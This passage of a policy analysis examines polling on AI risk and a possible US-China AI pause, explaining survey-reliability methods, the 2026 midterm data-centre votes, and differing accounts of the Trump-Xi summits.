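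The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that a "clear majority" in all 11 countries see China as ahead, which is probably too strong. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* gives the share as "at least 40%" in Canada, Britain and France. A share of 40% can put China first without being a majority when many respondents say they don't know.

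The American result is also less certain than it appears. Futurism reports that 51% of Americans said the United States was leading, 24% said China and 25% didn't know. The June survey by Pew Research Center described earlier found the opposite order, with 12% for the United States and 36% for China, but it offered "about equal" as an answer. Even if the 18% who chose that answer, plus enough of the unsure to reduce their share from 33% to 25%, had picked the United States instead, its share would be only 38%. The extra option therefore can't explain the whole difference, and the rest probably comes from the wording or from who took part. By Pew's figures, Americans would join the 11 publics that see China ahead.

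Beliefs about which country is ahead in AI could affect how people see a proposed pause. Someone who thinks China is ahead might see an American proposal as a way for the United States to catch up, while someone who thinks the United States is ahead might see it as a real concession.

GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that just over a third of the poll's respondents placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. Many described AI taking control, but fears of job losses and misuse were also common, so not everyone in that third can be counted as holding the shared-threat view.

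None of these reports mentions a question about treaties or joint limits. The closest question was about data, and more than three quarters of respondents thought it important to keep theirs inside their own country. These respondents might dislike having foreign inspectors in their country's data centres, although inspectors could count chips without reading anyone's files.

### Choosing between national and international rules

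*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the seven-country experiment described earlier, tested opinion on international rules more directly. In it, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare, and chose one proposal from each pair. The proposals varied at random in their purpose (people's safety or innovation), in who would write the rules (governments or technology firms) and in whether the rules would be national or international.

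Respondents chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, but international proposals only about 3 points more often than national ones. These gaps somewhat understate the preferences, because purpose and level of rules were each the same in both proposals about 43% of the time and so could not affect the choice. In the 57% of choices where the proposals differed in purpose, the gap was about 21 points (12/0.57). In the 57% where they differed in level, it was about 5 points (3/0.57). Respondents therefore chose safety over innovation in about 60% of direct comparisons, and international over national rules in about 53%.

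That slight overall preference came from the five countries other than China and the United States, and it was clearer for warfare than for the workplace or policing. Lundgren and Tallberg relate the difference between countries to research on trade and the environment, in which people's preferences reflect their country's competitive position. If the same is true of AI, some people in Brazil or Germany may support the limits because they would mainly restrict other countries.

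The experiment measured perceived risk on a scale from 1 ("always an opportunity") to 7 ("always a risk") for human society. People who see both great promise and great danger have to answer somewhere in the middle, as do people who see little of either.

The researchers measured willingness to give up sovereignty by asking whether the respondent's country should work with others on global problems "even if this reduces" its national sovereignty. People who agreed more strongly also preferred international AI rules more strongly. But the question didn't mention AI, and someone who would share power over fishing or the climate might refuse to share it over a technology with military uses.

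People who saw more risk in AI more strongly favored safety over innovation. The common-danger hypothesis predicts that they would also more strongly favor international rules, but none of the study's eight hypotheses addressed this. Researchers could test it with the same data, in five countries where rivalry with Washington or Beijing matters less.

Respondents who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety relative to innovation than other respondents did, but the two groups did not differ detectably on international rules. Most of these high-status respondents have no influence over AI policy, so they are only a rough stand-in for the officials who would negotiate a treaty.

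### Treaties, bans and worries about jobs

Britain has the most direct polling on superintelligence outside the United States. Much of it comes from YouGov polls sponsored by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for superintelligence to be treated as a threat to national and global security. More than 125 British lawmakers support the campaign, according to Fortune (2026). ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reports that 60% of respondents supported an international treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI, while 78% supported a global watchdog and 8% opposed one.

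A later YouGov poll of 2,344 adults suggests that support for a ban has lasted. Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows* reports that 60% favoured banning the development of smarter-than-human AI and 87% wanted developers to prove their systems were safe before release. In ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), 73% favoured "halting the quick development of superintelligence". This figure is the least useful of the three because respondents could have taken the wording to mean either stopping development or only slowing it.

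The 60% support for a treaty is better evidence because it concerns a real, international limit. But the question doesn't specify whether China would sign or whether anyone would check compliance. British voters might also think a ban would do Britain little harm, since they see the leading AI companies as mostly American or Chinese.

In continental Europe, pollsters have asked more about regulation in general. YouGov found in 2025 that between 55% and 73% of people in each of seven EU countries thought effective regulation was more important than encouraging AI development. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) describes an 11-country survey from spring 2024 in which most people in every country wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI. Support ranged from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain.

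Much of this demand may have little to do with a common danger. Sacchi and Buzzelli found that support for strict regulation of workplace AI fell sharply when respondents read that AI would create new jobs as well as destroy old ones. A government can protect jobs with national laws, without China's help. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert 2026) reports widespread worry about jobs as the main finding of Pew's latest survey of 37 countries.

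No published Indian or Japanese survey seems to have asked about a treaty to limit superintelligence, though large international surveys cover both countries. Ipsos (2026), for example, interviewed about 1,000 adults online in each of 21 countries for Google, which has an interest in how people see AI. General worry appears low in India, where 19% of people were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with about half of Americans (Axios, *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety*, 2025). Yet Indians in the seven-country experiment preferred international rules, while showing only a modest preference for safety. Perhaps they want a say in rules that richer countries would otherwise write, and so would have a reason to join an agreement even without much fear of AI.

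### How a ranking of countries can reverse

An agreement would also need somebody to run it, and two Pew surveys appear to contradict each other on whom people trust with AI. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports medians across 25 countries of 53% who trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, 37% who trusted the United States and 27% who trusted China. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) gives the reverse order, with medians of 43% for China, 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU.

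The second set of figures covers only seven middle-income countries, whereas nine of the 25 countries in the first set belong to the EU. Opinion may have changed as well, since a Pew researcher noted that views of China had improved in many middle-income countries. To measure that change, an analyst would have to compare only the countries surveyed in both years.

The answer options can also affect the results. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings in 34 of 37 countries. Pew also surveyed 37 countries that year, and found that a median of 37% of people were more worried than excited and a median of 41% were equally worried and excited. That leaves about a fifth who were more excited, though medians needn't add up to 100%. People with mixed feelings could make a country look hopeful in one poll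 and worried in the other.

Translation can subtly change what a question means. The German word *Sicherheit* and the Chinese word *anquan* each cover both "safety" and "security", so a short question about "AI safety" could make some people think of an accident and others of foreign hackers. Lundgren and Tallberg, who wrote their questionnaire in English and had professionals translate it, used a fuller phrase, "people's safety against AI harms", which reduces the problem. Pollsters often ask a second translator to turn the question back into English without seeing the original. This catches plain errors, but it can miss a word that sounds more alarming in one language than in another.

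People in different countries also use rating scales differently. Some readily choose the highest numbers, and others stay near the middle. In this invented example, people rate the threat from AI and four unrelated threats from 1 to 7.

| Invented country | Threat from AI | Average of the other threats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.8 | 5.7 | 0.1 |
| B | 5.1 | 4.4 | 0.7 |

People in country A rate AI as a greater threat than people in country B do, but they also give nearly everything else a high rating, whereas AI stands out much more in B. Subtracting each country's ratings of other threats from its AI rating therefore ranks B higher. This correction is fair only if the other threats are about equally serious in both countries. People in A might have good reason for their high ratings, such as a hostile neighbour.

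A better check is to have everyone rate the same imaginary event, such as an AI fault that cuts off a city's electricity for a day. If people in country A rate that event higher too, they probably use the scale differently. Asking people to choose between two proposals largely avoids the problem, because nobody has to decide what a 5 means. In the seven-country experiment, China ranked first when people rated their support for regulation, but was one of the two countries with the weakest preference for safety when people chose between proposals. However, the two questions also measured different things.

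Online samples distort comparisons most where many people are offline. Lundgren and Tallberg used online panels in India, Brazil and South Africa as well as in richer countries. They set quotas for age, gender and education, but people who are offline may still see AI differently from people online who match them on all three. Axios reports that heavy internet users tend to be more enthusiastic about AI, while Pew found that people who have heard more about it are more likely to expect job losses. An online poll could therefore exaggerate either excitement about AI or fear for jobs, depending on the question.

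Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 68% of internet users in a poorer country support an AI treaty and 60% do in a richer one, so the poorer country ranks first in an online poll. If only half of its adults are online and 40% of the others support the treaty, true support is 54% (0.5 × 68% + 0.5 × 40%). If nearly everyone in the richer country is online, true support there is still about 60%, and the richer country ranks first. A few hundred face-to-face interviews with people who are offline would at least show whether their views differ enough from those of internet users to matter.

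## Testing whether the answers are real opinions

Even with careful wording, translation and sampling, a poll can't measure an opinion that a respondent doesn't have. Many people answer anyway, out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. In 1980, George Bishop and colleagues reported that about a third of the people they surveyed around Cincinnati gave an opinion on the "Public Affairs Act", a law that did not exist. Most Americans have probably given little thought to an AI agreement with China, so some of the majorities in AI polls may not reflect real opinions either.

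### Three explanations for unstable answers

The political scientist Philip Converse called such answers non-attitudes. His *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) used a survey that interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected from guessing. One question asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. People's 1956 answers to that question predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1956 answers should have predicted the 1960 answers less well. Converse concluded that a minority had firm opinions on the question and that everyone else answered more or less at random.

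The 13 in 20 figure gives a rough idea of how small such a minority could be. If a share *s* of people have firm opinions and the rest toss a coin each time, the share who take the same side twice will be *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. This equals 13 in 20, or 65%, when *s* is 30%.

Christopher Achen replied in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) that much of the instability came from poor questions. Someone with a settled but moderate view may agree with a vague statement one year and disagree with it two years later. Settled opinions measured with random error would also produce links between answers that don't weaken over time, so Converse's evidence fits this explanation too. To choose between the two explanations, Achen checked whether the errors were larger among people with less education or less interest in politics, as they should be if ignorance causes them, and found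 very little difference. Once he corrected for the errors, the underlying opinions looked very stable.

John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) argues that most people hold a mixture of reasons for leaning one way or the other, picked up from news and conversation, and answer a pollster using whichever come to mind. Suppose someone has absorbed three reasons to slow AI down and two reasons to race China, and answers according to the first that comes to mind, with each equally likely. This person will favour slowing down 60% of the time and give the same answer in two interviews only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). That is close to the 50% expected from coin-tossing, even though all five reasons are sincere.

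If everyone were like this, every poll would find about 60% in favour of slowing down. A steady total is therefore weak evidence that individuals have steady opinions.

Zaller's account seems to fit AI best. Many Americans want both oversight and leadership, and support for caution tends to fall when a question reminds them that the US could lose to China. But many AI questions are vague enough that Achen's explanation could account for part of the instability.

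### How unreliable answers hide a correlation

The reliability of a question is the share of the variation in its answers that reflects real differences between people. The rest is random error, which weakens any correlation between two questions:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of question 1 × reliability of question 2)

If the true correlation between fear of AI catastrophe and support for a joint ban is 0.4, and each question has a reliability of 0.5, the survey will show a correlation of 0.4 × √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.2. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation in support that is associated with fear, so an analyst will get 4% when the true figure is 16%.

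A weak link between fear of AI and views on policy may therefore be a moderate link measured badly. Researchers who decide in advance to treat any correlation between −0.1 and 0.1 as practically zero should make the correction first, because an observed 0.1 would mean a true 0.2 at these reliabilities. A very weak correlation would still be weak after the correction. The −0.05 that Zhang and Dafoe found between wanting cooperation with China and wanting military investment would become only −0.10. The correction also enlarges the margin of error. With 2,000 respondents, 0.20 ± 0.04 becomes 0.40 ± 0.08, even if the reliabilities are known exactly.

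Correcting for unreliability can also make two attitudes look less distinct. Sargent and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 between caring about American leadership in AI and worrying about Chinese leadership. If each question had a reliability of 0.7, the corrected correlation would be 0.8, and the two would be close to a single attitude. However, the correction assumes that the errors in the two answers are unrelated. That assumption fails when some people give high numbers to everything. Their habit raises the observed correlation, and the correction then inflates it further.

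Researchers can estimate a question's reliability by interviewing the same people three times. For example, suppose answers correlate at 0.45 between consecutive interviews and at 0.405 between the first and third. If the question is equally reliable each time, its reliability is 0.45 × 0.45/0.405, or 0.5. This works because real changes of mind accumulate over the longer interval, while random error does not.

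A cheaper remedy is to ask several questions about each attitude and average the answers, so that some of the errors cancel out. The average of *k* questions that measure the same thing, each with reliability *r*, has a reliability of *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Averaging three questions that each have a reliability of 0.5 therefore raises the reliability to 0.75. If researchers measured both attitudes this way, the true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.3.

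### Testing opinions within a survey

The easiest test is to offer "not sure" and see how many people choose it. In the June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center, 33% were not sure whether the United States or China was more advanced in AI. The share was 38% among people who don't use chatbots and 28% among those who do. Yet 99% rated how important it is for the United States to lead, a question for which Pew lists no "not sure" answers. So at least 32% rated the importance of leading without being sure who leads. People can reasonably do that, but some of them might have chosen "not sure" on the second question too.

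Broader questions also leave many people undecided. Blue Rose Research (2026) found in January that 39% of Americans were pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society, 18% were optimistic and 29% were not sure.

RAND's question about whom people would trust to run advanced AI had no "not sure" option. The most common answer was "none of the above", which Sargent and colleagues read as a sign that many Americans have not yet formed clear preferences about such institutions. But someone with the very firm opinion that nobody should run these systems would also have chosen "none of the above". Offering both "nobody should run them" and "not sure" would have separated people with that opinion from the undecided.

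A harder test is to ask the same people again some weeks later. No pollster seems to have published such a test of support for a joint AI pause. TechNet and America's New Majority Project repeated their questions within a single interview, when people could still remember their first answer. Suppose 60% favoured a joint pause in each of two separate interviews. Everyone would give the same answer twice if all of them had firm opinions, but only 52% would if they all resembled the person with five reasons. A result of 76%, halfway between the two, would suggest that about half the public had firm opinions.

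Pollsters can also check what respondents know. In Pew's survey, respondents named China as the leader in AI three times as often as the United States, although American companies make the strongest public models. Some may have been thinking of robots or factories, but many were probably guessing. A person can know very little about AI and still sincerely want humans to control it. Ignorance matters more when forecasting opinion, because views may change as people learn. RAND found that people more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership. Learning about AI could therefore strengthen the rivalry view, but it's also possible that people who already cared about American leadership were more likely to learn about AI.

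A survey about a treaty could usefully test whether people know that the United States has let Russian inspectors check its nuclear missiles. People who don't know this may underestimate how realistic inspections are.

Surveys can test whether support would survive a debate by presenting counterarguments. In the University of Maryland surveys, large majorities still favoured inspected treaties on large AI programs and autonomous weapons after hearing the case against them. Support for limits on American AI held up less well when America's New Majority Project raised the threat of Chinese leadership. Even if asking twice caused part of the fall in support, an argument about China is probably a tougher test than one about intrusive inspectors.

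Opposition to data centres has proved harder to shift. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) describes focus groups run by Brent Buchanan of the Republican polling firm Cygnal. When participants heard that data centres support GPS navigation and Netflix, some replied that those services already worked well enough without more data centres.

### Naming the most important problem

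Few Americans bring up AI unprompted. Gallup (2026) asks "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and lets people answer in their own words. Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, which tracks the results, has no category for AI. The nearest one, the advancement of computers and technology, never exceeded 1% between March and September 2026. Some worry about AI is probably counted under other categories, since a person who fears losing a job to AI might answer "jobs".

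Other pollsters offer a list or ask about one issue at a time, and they get higher results. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that 3% of voters in an October NBC News poll called AI data centres the country's most important issue. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that 56% of voters in November said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

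| Poll | What people had to do | Share choosing AI or a related answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March–September 2026 | Name the most important problem without a list | at most 1% |
| Cygnal, November 2026 (Mills) | Say what drove their vote | 1% |
| NBC News, October 2026 (Reason) | Choose the country's most important issue | 3% |
| The Argument, 2026 | Choose their top two issues | 6% |
| Election poll, November 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks) | Say how much it affected their vote | 56% |

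The first three polls count only people who put AI ahead of every other issue. The last poll let voters call any number of issues a major factor, and Hiscott and Hendrycks note that more people cited corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. The 56% shows that AI and data centres matter to many voters once somebody mentions them. The low figures are a better guide to salience, meaning how much an issue matters to people when they think about politics or vote.

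AI's salience may be growing from this low base. Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in early 2026, but found that its importance had grown more over the previous year than that of any other issue.

### What voters gave up in November 2026

The last test is to ask what people would sacrifice for their opinion. Polls have asked Americans whether they would accept slower progress or the loss of their lead to China, but these sacrifices are hypothetical and fall on the whole country. A pollster could make them more personal by telling different randomly chosen groups that a joint pause would delay new medicines by one or five years, or reduce their retirement savings by 2% or 10%. If support barely fell as the sacrifice grew, it would probably last through negotiations over a real agreement.

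An election tests opinions on AI because some voters can act on theirs only by abandoning their party. In *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, Curi (2026) called the November midterms the first test of voter sentiment on the AI race. A few days before the vote, Mousicos suggested that fears about AI could influence who would control Congress, citing a Bryson Gillette poll in which 58% of registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But Reason reports that campaign operatives in both parties told the *New York Post* that messages against data centres were performing poorly.

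Democrats won control of Congress in the 2026 midterms, and some journalists attributed the win partly to AI. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that anger over data centres helped Democrats in key races. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia all ran on hard-line positions against data centres.

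The exit polls better support an older explanation. CBS News' *exit polls show how Democrats won in the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reports that voters who thought the economy was bad backed Democrats for the House. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy.

The most telling result on AI is in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), which reports that most self-identified Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. Most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats, which CBS News counts as a benefit to the party. But many of them would have voted Democratic anyway, so the exit polls can't show how many votes the issue changed.

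Candidates' results are just as hard to interpret. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by the AI industry's political groups lost, but it was a bad year for Republicans in general. Tomorrow Together, a group that backs candidates who support regulating AI, won all six races in which it spent money. If each of its candidates already had an 80% chance of winning, and the races were independent, there was about a 26% chance that all six would win even if the group's spending changed no votes.

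Reason adds that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It attributes this to Republicans having turned against data centres too, so that the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more willing to try the message.

None of this is evidence that AI safety moved many votes. The election debate was mostly about data centres, and Reason says voters' main concern about those was electricity prices. No published exit poll seems to have included a question about losing control of AI or about limits shared with China. A small effect is still possible. Even 1% of voters could decide a close race, since each one who changes sides shifts the margin by two votes, but Cygnal's 1% includes people who would have voted the same way regardless of AI.

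### Whether a quiet majority can be activated

Some sceptics conclude that polls on AI are worthless as forecasts. They argue that a president who ignored the majority who favour caution would lose few votes, because hardly anyone votes on the issue. They also argue that the public has heard only part of the argument, and that a campaign about China could change many minds. Cygnal's November 2026 poll supports the sceptics. Only 1% of voters said that AI drove their vote, even after a month of alarming warnings from AI companies' leaders and staff.

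Data centres are the best evidence for the opposite case, that a majority can stay quiet for years and then matter a great deal. Reason calls them a practical non-issue as late as 2025. In November 2026 there were 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and Mills reports that opponents of development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Reason, writing the day after the election, counted two defeats for the opponents instead of one. The law professor Nathaniel Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes. Such measures tend to reach the ballot where a dispute already exists, so the 40 victories overstate opposition in the country as a whole. Still, it would have been a serious mistake to dismiss the issue in 2025 because so few people mentioned it.

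Ballot measures and candidate elections produced such different results because a Republican could vote against a data centre and for a Republican candidate on the same day. Polls that measure which side people take therefore help predict what they will do when they face a direct question. To predict whether they will punish a politician who ignores them, it is more useful to measure salience, meaning how much the issue matters to them.

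Opinions about AI are a poor predictor of who wins elections, as sceptics say, but sceptics go too far in calling them worthless. Polls by sponsors with different interests have found a general wish for caution, and much of it has survived counterarguments, so it would probably last if AI became a bigger issue. Support for a joint pause with China is much harder to predict, because nobody has put it through most of these tests.

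Support for a joint pause would also be harder to mobilise than opposition to data centres. A data centre is a visible building that people associate with their own electricity bills, and few national politicians besides Trump defended data centres in 2026. A joint pause would be less tangible, and its opponents could say that it helped China. Americans also don't vote directly on treaties, so their support would have to affect which candidates they choose, and in November most Republicans who opposed a local data centre stayed with their party.

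## Reading what leaders and experts say, and what they sign

Presidents, ministers and their advisers would negotiate any joint pause, so their views matter at least as much as the public's. But they word their speeches, posts and signed statements for an audience, and readers can usually find whatever attitude they are looking for. On 19 November 2026, for example, President Trump spoke of AI guardrails shared with China and also opposed robust regulation. Someone who quoted only one of these remarks could present him as newly in favor of mutual restraint or firmly against it.

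### Coding statements

Researchers can avoid this by deciding which statements count before reading any of them. For autumn 2026, they might include everything the two presidents, their senior officials and the heads of five named companies said publicly about AI between 1 September and 30 November. Trump began calling AI "super intelligence", or SI, that September, so a search for "AI" alone could miss important American texts.

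Two people then read each statement separately and answer four questions:

1. Where does the speaker locate the danger: in AI itself, in the people who use it, in the rival country, or nowhere?
2. What remedy does the speaker propose?
3. Who is the audience?
4. What does the statement cost the speaker?

The first question separates the shared-threat view from the rivalry view. The last two help readers judge sincerity. A chip seller would risk sales by calling for fewer chips, but gives up nothing by calling AI safe. Removing speakers' names where possible also helps, because a coder who knows Trump wrote a sentence may read rivalry into it.

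Coders who guessed would still agree some of the time, so the plain percentage of agreement flatters them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose each coder decides that half of the statements locate the danger in AI itself. If both were guessing, they would both say yes to 25% of the statements and both say no to another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6, which means they reached 60% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

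The same 80% agreement can mean little when one answer is very common. If each coder says no to 90% of the statements, chance agreement is 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and kappa is about −0.11, slightly worse than chance. That could easily happen with a question such as "Does the speaker propose mutual restraint?", because few leaders do. Small sets also make kappa imprecise. With 50 statements, a kappa of 0.6 has a margin of error of about 0.22. Coders who score 0.6 should discuss their disagreements, tighten the definitions and try again on fresh statements.

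### From "hoax" to an incident channel

On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower AI development. Trump responded in posts two days later. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and claimed that only China was happy about the campaign against AI. Under the first question, these posts belong with the rivalry view because Trump denied that AI was dangerous and presented limits on it as helping China.

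Beijing initially made the opposite accusation. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), China's leadership and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to give the United States the advantage. Each government suspected that a slowdown would help the other. These accusations are good evidence of mutual distrust but weak evidence of which country would gain.

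Xi visited the White House on 24 September. Hours before the talks, Trump posted that super intelligence would be a big topic but added, "I want to leave it exactly where it is." China's foreign ministry then published an account in which Trump told Xi that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. The White House had published no account of its own by the next morning (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

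Trump may well have said this, since politicians often speak differently to guests than to voters. But a ministry that wants cooperation has a reason to select the other side's friendliest sentence and make it sound friendlier. Coders should therefore record it as a Chinese statement about Trump, separately from Trump's own words.

The written results of that visit are more reliable, because both governments published them. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both texts, which announce a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents. The Americans expected the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese "in" November, and the Americans wrote "SI" where the Chinese wrote "AI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports the White House's claim that both sides had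 agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese text of the following day still used "AI". The name hardly matters, but the discrepancy shows the risk of relying on one government's account of what both agreed.

Neither the dialogue nor the channel restrains either country. Two countries can develop AI as fast as possible and still want to call each other when something goes wrong. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The first official talks, in May 2024, produced no substantive agreement, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, and more than two years passed without another round.

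The two governments also seem to have wanted the talks for different reasons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying in May that the aim was to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", which places the danger in who uses AI. Quartz (2026) reports that China wanted technical rather than political talks, and a commentary from China's Fudan University lists unexpected failures and loss of control among the expected subjects. A common fear of terrorists gives both governments a reason to guard their models closely, but no reason to stop building better ones.

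### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and this time the accounts differed more. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports Trump saying, without details, that the leaders had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls them "minimum" instead. Joint guardrails suggest rules that bind both countries, while minimum guardrails might be only a short list of things each country avoids on its own. Without a published text, nobody can tell which Trump meant.

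Treasury Secretary Bessent gave a more specific account the next day, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

The Chinese account was broader and vaguer. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua attributed no remark about AI to Trump, presented human control as something Xi urged rather than something the two had agreed on, and did not mention military decisions.

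| Source | Subject | Presented as agreed? |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | Some guardrails, without details | Yes |
| Bessent | Humans in military decisions | Yes |
| Xinhua | Human control of AI in general | No, Xi's proposal |
| Written statements after the talks | Nothing on military decisions | No |

The last row comes from Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). The two governments could have reached a private understanding and left it out of their statements. Differences in emphasis are also normal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* points out that after the May summit, the White House's summary mentioned rare earths and China's main account did not. But the September agreement shows what these governments publish when they want to be held to a commitment, and they published nothing like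 it on military AI.

If Bessent's account is right, the understanding goes well beyond the one Xi reached with President Biden in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* recalls that earlier understanding as a precedent. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the new one would work. It could require a person to approve each strike, or only to switch the system on. Even the stricter version would leave companies free to train any model they liked.

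On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump also told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts his position with Xi's. Trump's remarks contradict "joint guardrails" less than they seem to, because a president can accept a few understandings with one rival and still reject laws and global bodies. Trump opposed such laws and bodies all autumn, but between September and November he came to admit that there was something to guard against.

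Officials' actions need coding as well. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, found that American officials were discussing guardrails while the president was still publicly rejecting them, so public statements in September understated the willingness to talk. Those in November may have overstated it, since Washington tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting, according to BigGo Finance. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, also describes the disputes over chips and export controls as unresolved.

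The table applies the four questions to the main statements. These codes are one reader's, so a kappa can't be calculated for them.

| Speaker | Danger | Remedy | Audience | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 12 September | AI itself, and Chinese dominance | Slower development | Government, other companies | Fairly high |
| Trump, 14 September | The rival | None | American public | Low |
| Both governments, 25–26 September | Unspecified "risks" | Talks, incident channel | Both publics | Low |
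| Xi, 19 November | AI itself | Coordination, human control | Trump, foreign and Chinese readers | Low |
| Trump, 19 November | "Bad elements" of AI | Management without robust regulation | Foreign leaders | Low |
| Bessent, 20 November | Military use of AI | Human involvement | American viewers | Low |

Only Amodei proposed slowing AI down. Among the political leaders, Xi's words come closest to the shared-threat view, but he gave up little by saying them, since China has fewer advanced chips than the United States and might gain from a slower race. A promise to admit inspectors to Chinese data centres would have been far better evidence that he sees AI as a shared threat.

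Britain's Andy Burnham offered another remedy on 30 November. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports his warning that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and his proposal for a "Manchester Compact". Britain would pursue the compact while chairing the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. A coder would record AI itself as the danger and common rules as the remedy, because the proposal sets no limit on how capable AI may become. The proposal also committed Burnham to little. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), he wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill, which would have imposed duties on companies sooner.

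### Company heads and the race argument

Amodei's essay goes against its author's commercial interest more than any other statement in the table, because Anthropic's revenue depends on better models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and asked for the government's help with international coordination.

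Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. A reasonable answer is that a company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, but if all companies slow down together, those already ahead may keep their lead. Calling for a common slowdown therefore costs a leading company less than it seems to, and slowing down without waiting for the others would be stronger evidence that its leaders believe the risks are serious. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, by contrast, called the risks overblown. He may be right, but a slowdown would cut demand for Nvidia's chips, so a coder should record the statement's cost to Nvidia as zero.

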